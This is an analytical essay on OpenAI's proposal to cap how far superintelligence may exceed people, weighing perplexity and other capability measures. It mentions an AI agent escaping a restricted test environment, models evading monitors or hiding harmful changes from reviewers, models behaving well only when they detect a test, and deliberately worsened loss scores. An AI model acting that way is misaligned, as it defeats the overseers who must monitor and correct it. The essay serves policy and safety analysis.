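In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman think limits would be needed even if AI were perfectly aligned, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

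Altman and Brockman assume that AI will pass the best experts, and they want to limit how far beyond them it goes. A forecaster asks whether AI has passed those experts to judge whether a transformation is near. Setting the limit too high is also a more serious mistake than setting a forecasting threshold too high. The forecaster would give a late warning, but a company that follows the limit may build a system it can't control.

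If the limits rise with human ability, AI could raise them by making people more capable. Suppose AI may find at most ten times as many security flaws in a week as the best human team. If the team finds 20, the limit is 200, and if better tools let the team find 50, the limit rises to 500. The team's best tool will probably be AI, so each new model would raise the limit for the next one. A limit relative to people therefore needs to measure what they can do either with only the tools available by a fixed date, as in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, or without AI.

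### What the proposal leaves open

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

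Downes is right that the proposal doesn't yet restrict anyone. If companies can raise a limit themselves and nobody penalises them for passing it, the limit will mainly hold back the companies that were already willing to wait. Altman and Brockman recognise part of this problem, since they argue for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. According to Constantin, they said that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment in September, and that the pause hurt its position against competitors.

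In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit the speed of AI development, to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control. It would give outsiders a role in enforcement that Altman and Brockman left undefined, but limiting the speed of development would still require an agreed way to measure it.

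### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token, or fragment of text, at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

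log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4, or 1.04. Raising *e* to this power gives the perplexity, 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every right token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

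Better prediction also allows better compression, because a computer can use shorter codes for tokens to which a model assigns a high probability. With ideal codes, the four tokens would take up 6 bits using the first model's predictions and 4 bits using the second's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI's abilities come mainly from learning to compress a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains this way. This first stage of learning is called pretraining, and "pretraining loss" is another name for log-perplexity.

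Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November so that companies could use the measure in shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
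|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | a model that began producing major results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | further transformative capabilities, in his forecast |

The differences look small partly because much of any program is easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an expression. A modest change in the average can therefore reflect a large improvement on the hard parts. Suppose models already predict nine tokens in ten with certainty. For log-perplexity to fall from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability they assign to the right token in the remaining tenth must rise about 4.5-fold.

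Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure used in laws, because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. None of those models would by itself bring its developer under California's law, but a perplexity limit could cover them.

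### A limit relative to people with no people in it

The proposed limit is about how far AI exceeds people, but calculating perplexity doesn't involve human performance. A company can therefore measure it without recruiting experts, and a number such as 0.76 stays the same when people get better tools. However, the number doesn't show whether a model is below an expert, level with one or far ahead.

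Asking programmers to predict the same code token by token would be a poor way to measure their ability, because their job is to write code that works, and several different next tokens may be equally good. A model might predict the code better than every programmer long before it could replace any of them.

People therefore have to use other tests to find out what models can do at each level of perplexity. Pachocki could link 0.76 to mathematics because a model with that score had already produced the results. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, with no comparable results to support it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

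Perplexity is nonetheless the nearest thing yet to the thermometer in Karnofsky's comparison with a pan of water. He doubted that experts would ever agree on a scale for AI capability, but anyone with the model and the text can check its perplexity. However, nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI could set a limit at 0.72 and measure it precisely, but it would have to guess whether a model at 0.73 was safe.

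### A sevenfold acceleration in 2026

Pachocki's figures cover 13 models, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI code that the company kept out of their training. Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

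The acceleration greatly shortens the warning a limit would give. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the 2026 rate. Companies would have only that long to agree on what safeguards they needed at 0.70, develop them and show that they worked.

It isn't clear that the rapid fall will continue. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI may have been catching up. It had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems and then quickly applied the improvements it had accumulated, the fall would be steep even if AI had done little to speed up the research. gw presents this as the default explanation rather than an established fact. It is plausible, and if it is right,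 a straight-line forecast from the 2026 models would predict too fast a fall.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. One possible cause is that OpenAI measures perplexity on code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured 19 openly available models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and the three sets of scores were closely correlated.

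Differences in how models divide text into tokens can also distort comparisons. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 120, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 1.08. The second model appears worse only because it uses fewer, longer tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, notes a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in the trend in 2026.

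Broader capability indexes show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers published a possible explanation on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use additional output. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a model taking a difficult test may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A new model could be much better at prediction but gain less from that reasoning. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

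### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct answers and useful behaviour. This can greatly improve its reasoning while leaving its loss almost unchanged. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

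| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss is still informative, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which did not have the extensive reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, rank in the order their losses would suggest. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss does not reliably show that it is weak, which is a serious flaw in a ceiling meant to guarantee that a model is not too strong.

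His second objection is that companies could manipulate the number. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing it, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

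Companies normally want high scores on AI tests, and testers worry that a model has seen the questions in advance. Under a perplexity limit, a company that wanted to keep going would instead want its model to do badly. Testing on secret text wouldn't stop the company from making the model do badly on purpose. Evaluators would probably have to see how the company trained the model and check whether its loss was suspiciously high given its other abilities.

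Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company might stay under the limit by building a smaller pretrained model with more reinforcement learning, and end up with a less safe system.

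Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Kaplan's points, that companies could spend the time at the limit looking for better ways to train models. Once the limit rose, they might advance faster than they would have without the delay. A pause at each level helps only if safety research gains more from the extra time than capabilities research does.

### How much a limit might slow progress

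Ivanov's analysis gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He used release date and the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model to predict the capability scores of the 19 models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best openly available models overall.

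If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a limit would roughly halve the pace, so the best models would gain about 14 points over two years instead of 27. Ivanov calls a halving the most that such a limit could achieve, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75% of the normal rate of progress. He also doubts that the result will transfer, because the companies in his data were free to improve pretraining and had no special reason to concentrate on anything else. Under a limit, they would move researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed perplexity would probably speed up.

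Halving the pace could still be worthwhile because it would double the time available to develop ways of monitoring AI, provided safety research did not slow down too. But a limit that only slows progress cannot ensure that AI stays within a fixed distance of people. A model held at 0.70 would keep getting better at mathematics, programming and hacking, and its perplexity would not show how much it had improved.

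### Kaplan's several measures

By Kaplan's account, Pachocki suggested common limits based on loss and other measurements, not on loss alone. Companies would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The two scientists therefore disagree mainly about which other measurements are essential.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss:

- the overall capability of the finished model, on an index such as Epoch AI's
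- the model's ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI speeds up AI research

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models unavailable to the public. Kaplan also links the measures to Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a more advanced model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

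Using several measures makes it harder to get around a limit. Suppose companies had to stop when a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its capability score rose above 145. GPT-4.5 would meet the first condition and o3 the second, so both would trigger the limit. But if companies had to stop only when a model met both conditions, neither would trigger it. Companies that agreed on every measurement could still disagree about how to combine them, and each would have a reason to prefer the combination that suited its own models.

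The individual measures have weaknesses too. Like perplexity, the capability index has no human reference point, and its tests become less informative once models solve nearly all the questions. Estimating how much AI speeds up research was contentious when Anthropic applied its own threshold. Loss curves are hard to use as a shared measure because, as Kaplan notes, each company measures loss on its own data. The slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared, but not their heights. To apply a common limit of 0.70, the companies would have to measure loss on the same text and correct for how each model divides it into tokens.

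The test of whether a model can evade monitoring comes closest to measuring what Altman and Brockman want to protect. It measures the gap between the AI and the people and tools that supervise it, which is the gap that concerned Shah and colleagues. A limit based on monitoring would treat an AI with ordinary programming skill that could hide a harmful change from a tired reviewer as more dangerous than an AI with superhuman mathematical skill whose proofs a computer could check, while a limit based on general intelligence would rank them the other way around.

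However, passing such a test would be weak evidence if the model could detect the test and behaved well because of it. Evaluators would have to check for that separately. This is a reason to keep measures such as loss and overall capability, which can warn evaluators that a model might be able to detect tests and adjust its behaviour.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

A more basic objection applies to any limit on how much smarter AI may be than people. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that the amounts of a quantity must not only have an order but also be made up of smaller amounts, as a length of two metres is made up of two lengths of one metre. In Michell's view, psychologists assigned numbers to mental abilities without first establishing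 that the abilities had this structure.

An IQ score, for example, shows where someone stands relative to other people, with 100 as the average. The scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

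Perplexity measures prediction error, so this objection applies to it too, even though it is a precise mathematical quantity. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and a model with a loss of 0.68 would be 0.08 below the one that began producing major mathematical results. The equal drops in loss don't show that the two steps are equal increases in intelligence, or even that they matter to a similar degree.

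Brock considers Charles Spearman's work the serious reply. In 1904 Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and concluded that all intellectual activity shares a common function. If AI's abilities also tend to rise together, a single number can predict a good deal about a model even if nobody can define intelligence. Ivanov's results give this some support, since perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in capability scores among his 19 models.

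Spearman's finding doesn't fully answer Michell's objection, because tests can rank people or models in a similar order without measuring amounts of one underlying thing. The evidence is also weaker for AI, whose abilities are more uneven than people's.

The best reply is that a ceiling only requires ranking models reliably, not knowing how much intelligence each one has. A jeweller can use the Mohs scale to avoid scratching a stone without knowing how much harder one mineral is than another. Companies could likewise agree not to build models beyond a certain point on a scale if they had good evidence that people could still monitor models below it. Perplexity alone doesn't rank models reliably, since it puts GPT-4.5 above o3 in Kaplan's data, but a combination of measures might.

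The reply supports having a limit better than it supports the wording of OpenAI's proposal. "How smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" refers to a distance, but a ranking shows only the order of abilities, not how far apart they are. With a reliable ranking, companies could stop at the most capable model they could still monitor, but they could not calculate a permitted lead over people or decide how much to raise that lead when people's abilities improved.
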